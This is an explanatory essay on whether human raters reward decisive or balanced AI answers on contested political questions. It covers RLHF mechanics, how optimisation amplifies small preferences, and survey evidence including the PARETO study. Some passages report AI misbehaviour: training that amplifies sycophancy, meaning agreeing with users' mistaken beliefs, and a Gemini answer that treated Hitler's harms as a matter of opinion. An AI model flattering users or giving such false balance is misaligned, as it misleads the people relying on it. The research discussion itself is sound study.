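# Do human raters prefer decisive answers to balanced ones on contested questions?

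## Contested questions, kinds of answer, and how ratings train an assistant

Companies train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on human judgements. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Raters may be paid annotators, survey participants, or ordinary users who vote on answers. After many thousands of these choices, the developer adjusts the assistant to produce more answers like the ones raters picked. If the prompt is a sum or a piece of code, a rater can in principle check which answer is right. On contested questions, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unsettled, so raters have to judge the answers some other way. If they tend to favour answers that take a clear side, training will push assistants towards taking sides, even if no one intended it.

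### Four answers to one question

Take the question whether a city should move some of its police budget to social services. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, used a version of it as one of 20 policy issues on which they asked Americans to rate AI answers. An assistant could reply in at least four ways (the wording here is invented for illustration):

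- Decisive: "Yes. Police officers spend their days on mental-health calls and homelessness, and social workers do that work better. The city should pay for social workers."
- Balanced: "Supporters want trained social workers to answer mental-health calls. Opponents expect slower police responses, and think poorer neighbourhoods would suffer most. People who weigh those risks differently reach different conclusions."
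- Hedged: "Probably yes, though the evidence on what happens to crime afterwards is mixed, and a lot may depend on the city."
- Evasive: "This is a sensitive political topic, and everyone should form their own view."

A decisive answer commits to one side. A balanced answer presents the main opposing views with comparable care and does not choose between them. Hedging means marking claims as uncertain, with words like "probably" or "the evidence is mixed". An evasive answer avoids the substance of the question or, in the extreme case, refuses outright.

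Stray and colleagues had a language model, GPT 5.4, write the decisive answers from the perspective of the "for" side or the "against" side. For the balanced answer, the same model wrote one short paragraph from each side and a last sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. The researchers accept that refusing to answer can count as a form of neutrality, but they do not treat absence of slant as enough, because a refusal without slant can still get less approval than some other answer would.

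### Taking a side and sounding sure

It is easy to run two properties together here. One is whether the answer takes a side. The other is how confident it sounds. They vary independently, so there are four combinations:

| | Sounds confident | Sounds uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a side | "The city should move the money." | "The city should probably move the money, but the evidence on crime is thin." |
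| Takes no side | "The two camps disagree about which risk matters more, and no study can settle that for them." | "There may be something to both views, and it is hard to know what would happen." |

People tend to overlook answers that are confident but take no side. Such an answer states flatly what each camp believes and where they disagree, and it can be entirely right to do so. People also overlook hedged answers that do take a side, because "probably" sounds like fence-sitting. But anyone who reads "the city should probably move the money" knows which way the answer leans.

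Confusing side-taking with confidence makes experimental results hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher shows raters "The city should move the money" and "There may be something to both views, and it is hard to know", and 60% pick the first. The answers differ in both side-taking and confidence, so raters may like answers that take a side, dislike hedging, or some mix of the two. To separate these explanations, the researcher needs to include a confident balanced answer or a hedged partisan one. Stray and colleagues compare decisive answers, balanced answers and each model's default answer, but they don't vary hedging, so their design provides evidence about side-taking but little evidence about confidence.

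### Values and evidence

The police question combines an empirical question with a question of values. Evidence could in principle answer whether crime rises when a city cuts its police budget, but not how much extra risk of burglary the city should accept in exchange for better care of people in a mental-health crisis.

The possible faults in a decisive answer depend on whether the question is about values or unsettled facts. An answer to an unsettled empirical question can be wrong. An answer to a value question cannot be false in the way a wrong date is, but it can press one camp's priorities on a person who may not share them. Empirical claims should be hedged as much as the evidence warrants. Calibration measures this by checking whether, for example, claims made with 70% confidence are true about 70% of the time. Even-handedness is a different standard, which requires equal depth, engagement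 and quality of argument for opposing views, and an assistant could meet either standard while failing the other.

Questions with a settled factual answer fall outside both groups. Stray and colleagues included questions like "do you favor carbon taxes?" and excluded questions like "is climate change occurring?", where a two-sided answer would mislead.

Stray and colleagues also doubt that facts and values can be separated very well. People disagree about which sources to trust partly because their values differ, and learning what a policy does can change what a person wants from it. They suspect that most apparent disputes of fact are about sourcing and interpretation. Their doubt seems right about whole questions, most of which involve both facts and values. Separating the two is easier within an answer, where an assistant can report the evidence on crime with the doubt it deserves and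 then explain how different people weigh it. Because of the distinction, a survey on abortion or the death penalty, where values dominate, is weak evidence about how raters treat a hedge on a disputed point of medicine.

### From comparisons to a score

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. The method has three stages.

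1. The developer takes a model that merely continues text and trains it on example questions with good answers, roughly 10,000 of them in the early recipe, until it behaves like an assistant.
2. Raters compare answers from this assistant, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this.
3. The assistant answers a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

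The details of the second stage matter for contested questions. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on the subject shows how much rating screens vary. Annotators for early versions of Claude rated each pair of answers on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favor one. The public voting site Chatbot Arena (now Arena) let voters choose a tie. A rater who finds a decisive and a balanced answer about equally good can say so on Chatbot Arena but has to pick one on the eight-point scale. Nearly everyone then reduces the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a slight preference gets the same label as a strong one.

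Raters follow instructions as well as their own taste. OpenAI gave its InstructGPT annotators pages of guidance on ranking answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The reward model reduces everything that influenced the rater, including tone, format and length, to one number. If decisive answers are shorter or tidier than balanced ones, they may score higher for that reason.

The usual way to get from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, s(A) or s(B), and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

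P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100% as A pulls ahead. Only the difference counts: adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. Turned round, the formula gives the score difference that corresponds to a given preference p:

s(A) − s(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

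If raters choose the decisive answer over the balanced one 55% of the time, the gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. At 60% it is ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. Both are small compared with the gap of about 2.2 for a 90% preference.

A reward gap of 0.20 could come from a population in which every rater slightly but inconsistently prefers decisive answers, or from one in which 55 raters in 100 always prefer them and 45 never do. The formula treats these populations alike. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models can score one answer well above another even when raters were split.

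### How a small preference becomes a habit

In the third stage, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the assistant to get high scores, and a 55% preference among raters does not limit the preferred answer to 55% of outputs. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, a reward model that captures this split perfectly will score the majority's answer slightly higher. A model that maximises its expected score without any other constraint will then give that answer every time.

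Developers restrain the assistant by subtracting from its score a penalty that grows as its output drifts from that of the model it started as. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures this drift, and a number called β sets the strength of the penalty. The smaller β is, the further the assistant can move from its starting point to raise its score. Under the best possible policy with this penalty, the odds of giving answer A rather than answer B equal the odds before training multiplied by e^((s(A) − s(B))/β), where s is an answer's score.

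Here is what that does to an assistant that starts out giving decisive and balanced answers equally often, at three values of β that Xiao and colleagues tried in their experiments:

| Raters who prefer the decisive answer | Score gap | Decisive share, β = 1 | Decisive share, β = 0.5 | Decisive share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
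| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |

At β = 1 the assistant reproduces the division among raters. At β = 0.1 a 55% preference for decisive answers leads the assistant to give them almost always. The result also depends on the starting point. With the same preference and β = 0.1, an assistant that began with 20% decisive answers would end at about 65%. One that never gave a decisive answer would continue to give none, because the formula multiplies odds and zero odds stay zero.

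A developer can also skip reinforcement learning, have the model write several drafts, and keep the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N selection, and only the ranking of the drafts affects the choice. If half of all drafts are decisive and each of these scores slightly higher than every balanced draft, the highest-scoring of four drafts will be decisive 15 times in 16.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that optimisation makes a trait more common when the trait is over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. This holds for both penalised reinforcement learning and best-of-N. They focus on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear, but the proof covers any trait.

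They caution that a trait can win most comparisons and still have the lower average score, which applies directly to surveys of raters. Suppose that, for some prompt, decisive answers win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth pair the decisive answer is so abrasive that it wins only 1% of the time. The average win rate is 54%, yet decisive answers score about 0.09 lower on average, because on the logistic scale the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins. Gentle optimisation would make such an assistant less decisive, though under heavy optimisation a few extremely high-scoring answers can determine the result instead. So a figure like "54% prefer decisive answers" does not establish whether training would make an assistant more or less decisive.

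Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they used publicly available reward models to score 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-N selection then made endorsement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. This is decent evidence for amplification, but it is not evidence that decisiveness is among the traits amplified, since the questions had right answers and the trait tested was agreement with the user.

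Real training runs also lack the unlimited comparison data and exact optimisation that the theory assumes. By 2026 developers were putting their models through many more rounds of training than the 2022 recipe had, and a growing part of the work used rewards that a program can verify, such as a correct proof or a passing test. No program can verify an answer about police budgets, so preference judgements from people or other models remain the natural training signal for contested questions. The leading companies have not made public how hard they optimise for those judgements.

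### Four accounts of what raters reward

Training an assistant on ratings amplifies raters' preferences, but those preferences could take several forms on contested questions. Raters may prefer an answer that commits to a position, whichever position it is, over one that sets out several. They may instead prefer an answer that gives opposing views a fair hearing, even when they hold strong opinions themselves. They may prefer answers they agree with, in which case a decisive answer does well with people who share its position and badly with everyone else. Or raters may have no such consistent preference, and the pressure towards decisive answers may come from reward models and from automated judges, the language models that developers use in place of people to grade answers.

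## The case that raters reward answers that take a clear side

People usually ask an assistant a question because they want it answered. Someone who has to vote tonight on moving part of the police budget may already know that supporters talk about mental-health calls and opponents about response times. She lacks a judgement on which matters more, and a decisive answer provides one instead of leaving it to her, as a balanced answer does. It also gives her something to disagree with, which a list of arguments rarely does. If she thinks the assistant has made too little of burglary, she can say so.

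Raters also read quickly and have no right answer to check against, so they rely on signs of competence. An adviser who commits to a recommendation seems to know the subject. Many raters have also met assistants that decline to discuss politics at all, and a tired rater may see a balanced answer as a longer version of the same refusal.

If raters reward answers that take a clear side, decisive answers should beat balanced ones whichever side they take, and whether or not the rater already had an opinion. Little of the evidence tests this directly. Most of it comes from researchers who searched existing records of raters' choices for traits that the winning answers shared.

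### What voters on Chatbot Arena picked

The widest search of this kind is by Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*. They start from pairs of answers between which a person has already chosen. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main experiments, reads each pair and marks which answer shows a given trait more, for 40 traits such as politeness, verbosity and making confident statements. It can also mark both answers or neither. The researchers then compare these marks with the human choices and give each trait a "strength":

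strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer has more of the trait than the other. The other term, κ, is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of how much two sets of judgements agree beyond chance. Findeis and colleagues set chance agreement at 50%, so κ equals 2a − 1, where a is the share of those pairs in which the person picked the answer with more of the trait. κ ranges from −1, if people never pick that answer, to 1, if they always do.

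Strength is the number of wins minus losses, divided by the total number of pairs. A strength of +0.10 for confident statements means that the more confident answer won about ten more times than it lost per 100 pairs.

Findeis and colleagues found that figure in 10,000 English-language Chatbot Arena conversations collected between June and August 2024. The table lists it alongside figures for other traits. The last column is derived from their published κ values.

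| Trait | Strength | Pairs in which the answers differed | Wins for the answer with more of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | +0.17 | 71% | 62% |
| Verbosity | +0.16 | 96% | 58% |
| Confident statements | +0.10 | 43% | 62% |
| Acknowledging limits or uncertainty | −0.05 | 27% | 41% |
| Refusing to answer | −0.05 | 7% | 13% |
| Avoidant tone | −0.07 | 11% | 17% |

When two answers differ in confidence, raters pick the more confident one as often as they pick the better-formatted one when formatting differs, and slightly more often than they pick the longer one when length differs. Confidence has a somewhat smaller overall effect than headings and bullet points, mostly because answers differ in confidence less often than in formatting.

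Answers that admitted uncertainty and refusals both score −0.05, but voters reacted to them very differently. Voters mildly disliked answers that admitted uncertainty, which still won four times in ten. Refusals lost about seven times in eight, and they score no worse than −0.05 only because they were rare. The firmest conclusion this evidence supports is that Arena voters want the assistant to engage with the question.

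Training can turn a 62% win rate into a strong habit only if voters are rewarding confidence itself, and there is reason to doubt that they are. The answers Gemini marked as more confident also tended to be marked as more factually correct, better structured and richer in examples. Voters may have been choosing the stronger model's answer, which also happened to be more confident. Findeis and colleagues say that their measure is a correlation and does not show why voters chose as they did.

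If voters do like answers that take a clear side, the results for two other traits suggest that they also want the argument for it. Conciseness scored −0.09, so voters tended to prefer the longer answer. In the few pairs where one answer gave a conclusion without its full reasoning, that answer won only about 37% of the time.

It is also unclear how reliably anyone can tell which of two answers is more confident. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs by hand. When both saw a difference in confidence, they chose the same answer 67% of the time, compared with 89% for verbosity and 50% expected by chance. Gemini matched their combined judgement in a respectable 84% of cases. But when the researchers had a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, repeat some of the work, its labels differed sharply from Gemini's on this trait. In a comparison of GPT-5.1 Chat with the older GPT-4o, Gemini's labels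 rated the newer model as less confident (a strength of −0.12), while Claude's rated it as much more confident (+0.44). I would therefore trust the sign of the Arena result more than its size.

### Conversations about controversial topics

Most Arena prompts have nothing to do with contested questions, but Findeis and colleagues ran the same analysis on two other collections, PRISM and MultiPref. PRISM is much more relevant, with about 8,000 conversations that focus on controversial and value-laden topics, rated by a demographically varied group of people. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses to general prompts, and two experts and two non-experts judged each pair.

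| Trait | MultiPref: wins (strength) | PRISM: wins (strength) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident statements | 65% (+0.06) | 61% (+0.10) |
| Acknowledging limits or uncertainty | 53% (+0.01) | 48% (−0.01) |
| Avoidant tone | 49% (0.00) | 41% (−0.06) |
| Refusing to answer | 59% (+0.01) | 34% (−0.05) |

Confident answers had nearly the same win rate in all three collections, but raters' dislike of admitted uncertainty almost disappeared on PRISM. Rarity can't explain this, because answers differed in admitted uncertainty in 36% of PRISM pairs, more than on Arena.

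One possible reason is that admitting it cannot settle a question is more fitting for an assistant when the question is about values. An assistant that says it cannot settle whether abortion is wrong is telling the truth, but users can reasonably expect it to know the boiling point of ethanol. PRISM raters also favoured answers with more ethical considerations, which won about 64% of the time. Such answers need not be balanced, but the result does little to suggest that raters were impatient for a verdict.

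Answers that avoided the question or refused still lost on PRISM, but by a much smaller margin than on Arena. MultiPref is the exception, as refusals there won slightly more often than not. Some of its prompts come from Anthropic's data on harmful requests, where declining can be the right response.

### Liking certainty and disliking hedges

When raters prefer a confident answer to a less confident one, they may be rewarding emphasis ("I'm certain that..."), penalizing hedging ("I'm not sure, but maybe..."), or both. Separating these effects requires emphatic, plain and hedged versions of the same answer. The difference in ratings between the emphatic and plain versions measures the reward for certainty, and the difference between the plain and hedged versions measures the penalty for hedging. Comparing only emphatic and hedged answers gives the sum of the two effects.

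Penalizing hedging in training pushes an assistant towards plain statements, but rewarding certainty would push it further, towards claiming to be sure.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined how annotators responded to expressions of certainty and doubt in four preference datasets used to train an open-source reward model. They counted "strengtheners" (phrases that express certainty) and "weakeners" (phrases that express doubt) in chosen and rejected answers. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). In direct comparisons, annotators picked answers with weakeners 9% less often than plain answers and 8% less often than answers with strengtheners. They also preferred plain answers to those with strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues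 conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty but not towards certainty.

These differences are small, about half a percentage point for weakeners, and large samples can make small differences statistically significant. Phrase counts also don't show why an answer lost. When the same researchers gave language models multiple-choice questions, answers with weakeners were right 32% of the time and answers with strengtheners 53%. If the preference data follow a similar pattern, annotators who rejected hedged answers were sometimes just rejecting wrong ones. The finding that emphasis gave answers no advantage seems safer, since the obvious confound, accuracy, would have favoured the emphatic answers.

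Another of their experiments helps explain this. Twenty-five participants saw 106 trivia questions, each with only the opening words of an AI agent's reply, and decided whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time after a strengthener, and about as often after a plain opening such as "The answer is". After a weakener, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. People evidently hear a plain statement as already confident, so adding emphasis makes little difference.

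This may reconcile Zhou and colleagues with the Arena results. An AI annotator asked which answer makes more confident statements will presumably pick a plain answer over a hedged one, so the whole +0.10 could reflect a penalty for hedging. The PRISM results fit this explanation less well, because the penalty for admitting uncertainty nearly disappeared there while confidence kept its advantage. Correlations can't show whether those raters liked a confident manner for its own sake or Gemini's judgments of confidence also reflected other qualities, such as fluency and detail.

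An older study did manipulate confidence. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write answers under hidden instructions. One instruction was to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable, and another was to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Separate groups of crowdworkers then rated the answers' quality, marked their errors, and scored their assertiveness. Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. The assertive answers were rated slightly higher in quality than answers written with no such instruction, while the cautious ones got the worst ratings of all, as one would expect if raters marked down caution more than they rewarded assertiveness.

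The error marks suggest how confidence might win votes that it does not deserve. Hosking and colleagues checked a sample of the answers themselves, and their counts of answers with factual errors differ sharply from the crowd's:

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found errors in | The researchers found errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

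The crowdworkers rated the assertive answers the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, the reverse of the actual order. The researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive group. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which probably explains some of their accuracy. Still, if raters miss errors in confident-sounding text, they could overrate the accuracy of firm answers on questions where the evidence is disputed and errors are harder to spot.

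The quality ratings are weaker evidence. Telling a model to write as if unfamiliar with the topic changes the content of its answers as well as adding hedges. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given that instruction said it knew little about it and described making ordinary gin instead. A rater who marks this down is objecting to an unhelpful answer. The cautious instruction also raised the rate of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the researchers left refusals out of the error comparison in the table. Crowdworkers also rated how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a good answer would score well on that almost by definition.

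In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores for 900 answers and used a regression to estimate how much each of ten kinds of error lowered them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most, and much more than factual errors did, so here too the clearest preference is against evasive answers.

### From sounding sure to taking a side

This evidence is about the manner of an answer, not whether it takes a side. The 40 traits in *Feedback Forensics* include neither taking a side nor presenting several views. Zhou and colleagues counted phrases that express doubt or certainty, whatever position the answer took. Hosking and colleagues used prompts that asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, where there is usually no side to take.

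A preference for confidence supports a preference for decisive answers only if answers that don't take a side tend to sound unsure or avoidant. This is somewhat plausible for assistants. A reply that calls the issue complex, mentions that people hold many views and stops there may be an attempt at balance, but a rater could fairly call it avoidant. In 30% of PRISM pairs, one answer was more avoidant than the other, and the more avoidant answer lost 59% of the time. If many of these losing answers were thin attempts at balance, raters were in effect rewarding the other answer in the pair, which will sometimes have taken a clear side.

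But a developer could respond to the same votes by improving its balanced answers. The three collections contain no evidence that raters would mark down a balanced answer that sounds confident, and raters who dislike hedging could prefer it to a decisive answer that says "probably".

The missing trait can at least be measured, because Findeis and colleagues let users of their toolkit add their own traits. When they ran another program that generates traits automatically on 1,000 MultiPref pairs, one of the traits it generated for the non-expert ratings was "Inclusivity of Perspectives". Stray and colleagues' survey addresses the question more directly, because its raters judged decisive and balanced answers on the same policy issues.

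In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) also ran an experiment that varied whether a chatbot took a side. They had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps environmental protection, each with one of three chatbots built on GPT-3.5. The reinforcing chatbot agreed with whatever the participant argued, the opposing one disagreed, and the balanced one offered an argument for the participant's view and an argument against it. Participants then debated the topic with a person, and afterwards rated their trust in the chatbot on a seven-point scale.

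The balanced chatbot averaged 5.49, the reinforcing one 5.17 and the opposing one 4.56. Only the gaps between the opposing chatbot and the other two were statistically significant. Neither opinionated chatbot beat the balanced one, even though the reinforcing one agreed with the participant at every turn. If people valued a clear side as such, both should have scored higher than the balanced one.

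The result is weak evidence against the case. The study covered one rather abstract topic, on which few participants are likely to have had deep convictions. Participants rated their trust partly on whether the chatbot's advice seemed objective, which favors a chatbot that argues both sides. They were also preparing for a debate, when arguments from both sides are especially useful, and nobody saw two answers side by side and chose one. Song and colleagues found that the opposing chatbot also had merits for users. Of the people who talked to it, 59% changed their stated opinion, compared with 31% of those who talked to the balanced one, and several praised its reasoning.

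The opposing chatbot also had no fixed position, because it had instructions to disagree and changed sides when a participant came to agree with it. Two participants complained about this, and one called the chatbot unreliable because it had switched to her opinion when she questioned it. Some of the distrust may therefore reflect inconsistency, which a single decisive answer would not show.

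## The case that raters reward balance on contested questions

Someone who asks an assistant about abortion or gun control knows the country is divided over it and can usually name the main arguments on the other side, even if she thinks they are bad. She therefore notices when an answer leaves them out. This makes one-sidedness easier to catch than factual errors, which raters often miss in confident prose. She may then suspect the assistant of promoting one side and trust it less on everything else, even where she agrees with it.

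People also hold different speakers to different standards. A football fan may enjoy a commentator who supports her club, but she doesn't want a referee who does. If raters see an assistant as more like the referee, they may mark it down for taking sides even when it agrees with them. A balanced answer is also easy for them to accept, since it states their own view in a form they recognise and doesn't say they are wrong.

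The strongest version of this view is that raters prefer a balanced answer even to one that argues their own position. The evidence mostly supports a weaker version, in which raters like a balanced answer nearly as much as one that argues their side, and far more than one that argues the other side. Balanced answers would then do best with a mixed audience, but not with one that already agrees with the one-sided answer.

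### The PARETO survey

The best evidence comes from the survey by Stray and colleagues, who released the ratings as a dataset named PARETO. They recruited 7,434 Americans through the survey platform Prolific and set quotas of 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals.

For each of the 20 issues, the researchers chose one question that captures the main disagreement, with wording close to what pollsters have used for years. They used each participant's answer to place her on the "for" or "against" side. They did not use party membership, which is sensible because most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers across the issues they saw. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty followed the usual left-right divide only loosely.

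The prompts came from Reddit, with light editing. Each issue had ten, two at each of five levels from "strongly for" to "strongly against". Some were neutral ("Should Abortion be legal?") and others loaded ("Why isn't affirmative action racist?"). The researchers collected eight answers to each of the 200 prompts, which makes 1,600 in all:

- Five were default answers, one each from GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick, with no instruction beyond length and light formatting.
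- Two were the one-sided answers by GPT 5.4, which had instructions to state the arguments as facts and to leave out disclaimers.
- One was the balanced answer. GPT 5.4 made it by compressing the two one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length and adding an opening that addressed the user's question and the closing remark on trade-offs. The "for" paragraph came first in half of the cases.

The target length for every answer was 150 words or fewer, so balanced answers had to present two cases in the space a one-sided answer could use for one. The researchers also removed bold type and headings. Formatting won votes on Chatbot Arena, so removing it rules out formatting as an explanation of the results.

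For each of four issues, participants stated their own position, read one randomly chosen answer without knowing which model had written it, and rated how far they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair". They also wrote a short comment on what they liked or disliked.

### Approval scores and maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues convert the five-point scale to numbers from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"), with 0.5 for "neither". An answer's approval score from each side is the average rating from participants on that side. The table gives the scores for the statement "I approve of this AI response", averaged over the 20 issues.

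| Answer | Conservatives | Liberals | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% of issues | 60% of issues |
| Conservative side (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| Liberal side (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
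| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |

"Conservatives" and "liberals" here mean the people on the more conservative or more liberal side of each issue.

The last two columns concern the Pareto frontier. An answer is on the frontier if no other answer pleases one side more without pleasing the other side less. If the table's averages described a single issue, Grok's default would be off the frontier, because the balanced answer pleases both sides more. GPT's default would be on it, because the liberal answer pleases liberals more but conservatives much less, and the balanced answer pleases conservatives more but liberals slightly less.

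The answer with maximum equal approval is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides. If s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' scores for an answer y to a prompt x, and P(x) is the frontier, it is

y* = the answer y in P(x) that minimises |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Both conditions matter. Grok's average gap is only 0.01, the same as the balanced answer's, so the two would count as equally neutral if the gap were the only test, even though both sides liked Grok's answers a good deal less. Grok's gap is also small partly because opposite leans cancel out in the average. Liberals liked its answers more than conservatives did on abortion and universal basic income, while conservatives liked them more on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

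Stray and colleagues propose maximum equal approval as a definition of political neutrality. They borrow the idea from mediation, where a mediator needs the trust of both parties. Under their standard, people on each side can object when an answer presents their arguments weakly or the other side's misleadingly. One objection is that treating unequal groups equally can preserve the stronger group's advantage. The researchers reply that weighting both sides equally gives a minority more say than a headcount would, and that people often dispute which side has the power. They also accept that approval does not make an answer true, and leave open whether their standard would favour accurate answers. Their definition concerns what assistants should do, and a reader can reject it and still learn from the ratings what people like.

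### How well balanced answers did

The two sides' average scores for the balanced answers, 0.68 and 0.69, are almost identical. The design didn't guarantee this, since one side might have distrusted AI more or thought its own arguments were badly put. The balanced answers also scored highest of the eight kinds of answer when the two sides are weighted equally. The scores are respectable but not high, since the average would have been 0.75 if everyone had ticked "agree".

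The result counts against the idea that raters reward answers for taking a clear side, regardless of which side. Answers that argued against the participant's position scored 0.47 and 0.48, slightly below the neutral point, even though they were as clear and firmly worded as answers supporting it. A one-sided answer shown to an evenly divided audience would average about 0.61.

Strong reactions follow the same pattern. Stray and colleagues counted an answer as liked if the participant's average over all seven statements was at least 0.75, and as disliked if it was 0.25 or lower.

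| Kind of answer | Liked | Disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 42% | 4% |
| Default | 37% | 7% |
| One-sided | 34% | 14% |

These figures pool both sides, so the 14% includes many people who were reading their opponents' case. The comparison is fair for a developer who doesn't know who will ask, but it doesn't mean that people dislike one-sided answers that favor their own side.

The frontier figures are weaker evidence than they look, because an answer that one side likes better than every alternative is automatically on the frontier, however much the other side hates it. The conservative answers also reached 85% this way. The share of issues with maximum equal approval is a better measure. The balanced answers won 12 of the 20 issues on it, and the next best won three each. The researchers also tried replacing the gap between the two scores with their ratio and with the lower score, and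 the balanced answers won 60% of the issues each time.

Even so, the count by issue is noisy. Each kind of answer received about 186 ratings per issue, or 93 from each side if the sides were equal in number. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3, which is plausible on this scale, each side's average has a standard error of about 0.03. Chance will therefore sometimes decide which answer wins on an issue. The overall averages deserve more weight because they use around 1,900 ratings from each side for every kind of answer.

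Most of the gain from balance in those averages comes from conservatives. In the cleanest comparison, GPT wrote both the default and the balanced answers. Conservatives rated its balanced answers 0.68 and its defaults 0.60, while liberals rated them 0.69 and 0.72. Liberals also rated Claude's and Llama's defaults a point higher than the balanced answers. Four of the five models' defaults leaned liberal, meaning that liberals approved of them more than conservatives did, so a balanced version added something conservatives had been missing and took a little away from liberals. The liberals' ratings alone show no sign that they prefer balanced answers to these models' defaults.

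### What balance costs with people who already agree

On average, participants on both sides preferred an answer that argued their own position to the balanced one. Approval was 0.74 for the first and 0.68 for the second among conservatives, and 0.75 and 0.69 among liberals. Stray and colleagues describe the loss as less than 10% without specifying whether they mean points on the scale or a proportion of the starting score. The averages fit either reading, because approval in both groups fell by six points out of 100, or about 8% of the starting score. A six-point drop is roughly what would result if one participant in four moved down a single step, say from "agree" to "neither".

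Whether the figures are percentage points or proportions matters more for the two largest drops. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion. If that means points, the average conservative moved down a full step on the five-point scale. If it is a proportion, and they started near their overall average of 0.74, approval fell by about 19 points, or three-quarters of a step. Liberals' approval fell by 14% on moving police money to social services, which is either 14 points or about 10. On either reading, both drops are well above the average, and the drop on abortion is several times the average.

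The researchers say that these participants objected to seeing the other side's case at all. They rule out bias in the balanced answers because each side always got one paragraph. But two paragraphs of equal length can differ in quality, and GPT 5.4 may have written a poor short case against abortion. The survey can't separate these explanations. It would help to have committed opponents of abortion rewrite the same balanced answer. If quality was the problem, a better paragraph should recover some of the approval.

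Their explanation fits some of the comments. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". This complaint, which the researchers label false balance or "both-sidesism", appeared in 10% of the comments on disliked balanced answers. That is only about 15 comments, since participants disliked about 150 balanced answers in all.

The labels are also rough. A language model assigned them from the comments alone, and it labeled 7% of the comments on disliked one-sided answers as complaints of false balance, even though those answers did not present two sides. Some participants may have meant something else, or the model may have misread them, but a difference between 10% and 7% is weak evidence. More surprisingly, 45% of the comments on disliked balanced answers complained of one-sidedness. This is similar to the hostile media effect, in which people with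 strong views tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them.

Complaints about false balance would probably be more common in ordinary use than in PARETO, which left out questions with settled answers. In his essay *AI's Political Architecture*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall recalls that in February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini replied that this was for each person to decide. Few people would approve of that answer, even if they favor balance on abortion.

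A bigger problem for the idea that raters treat one-sidedness as a defect is that participants rated the balanced answer about as fair as one arguing only their own side. The average score for the statement "This AI response is fair" was at most 2% lower for the balanced answer. Stray and colleagues take this as good news, because balance barely reduced perceived fairness. But it didn't increase perceived fairness either. If people disliked one-sidedness as such, they should have rated an answer that left out their opponents' arguments as less fair, and on average they did not.

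### What participants said they liked

The comments on liked answers suggest some reasons why balanced answers did well with people who disagreed with each other. The table shows how often the researchers' labelling model found each one.

| Reason for liking the answer | Default | One-sided | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents both sides even-handedly | 29% | 14% | 66% |
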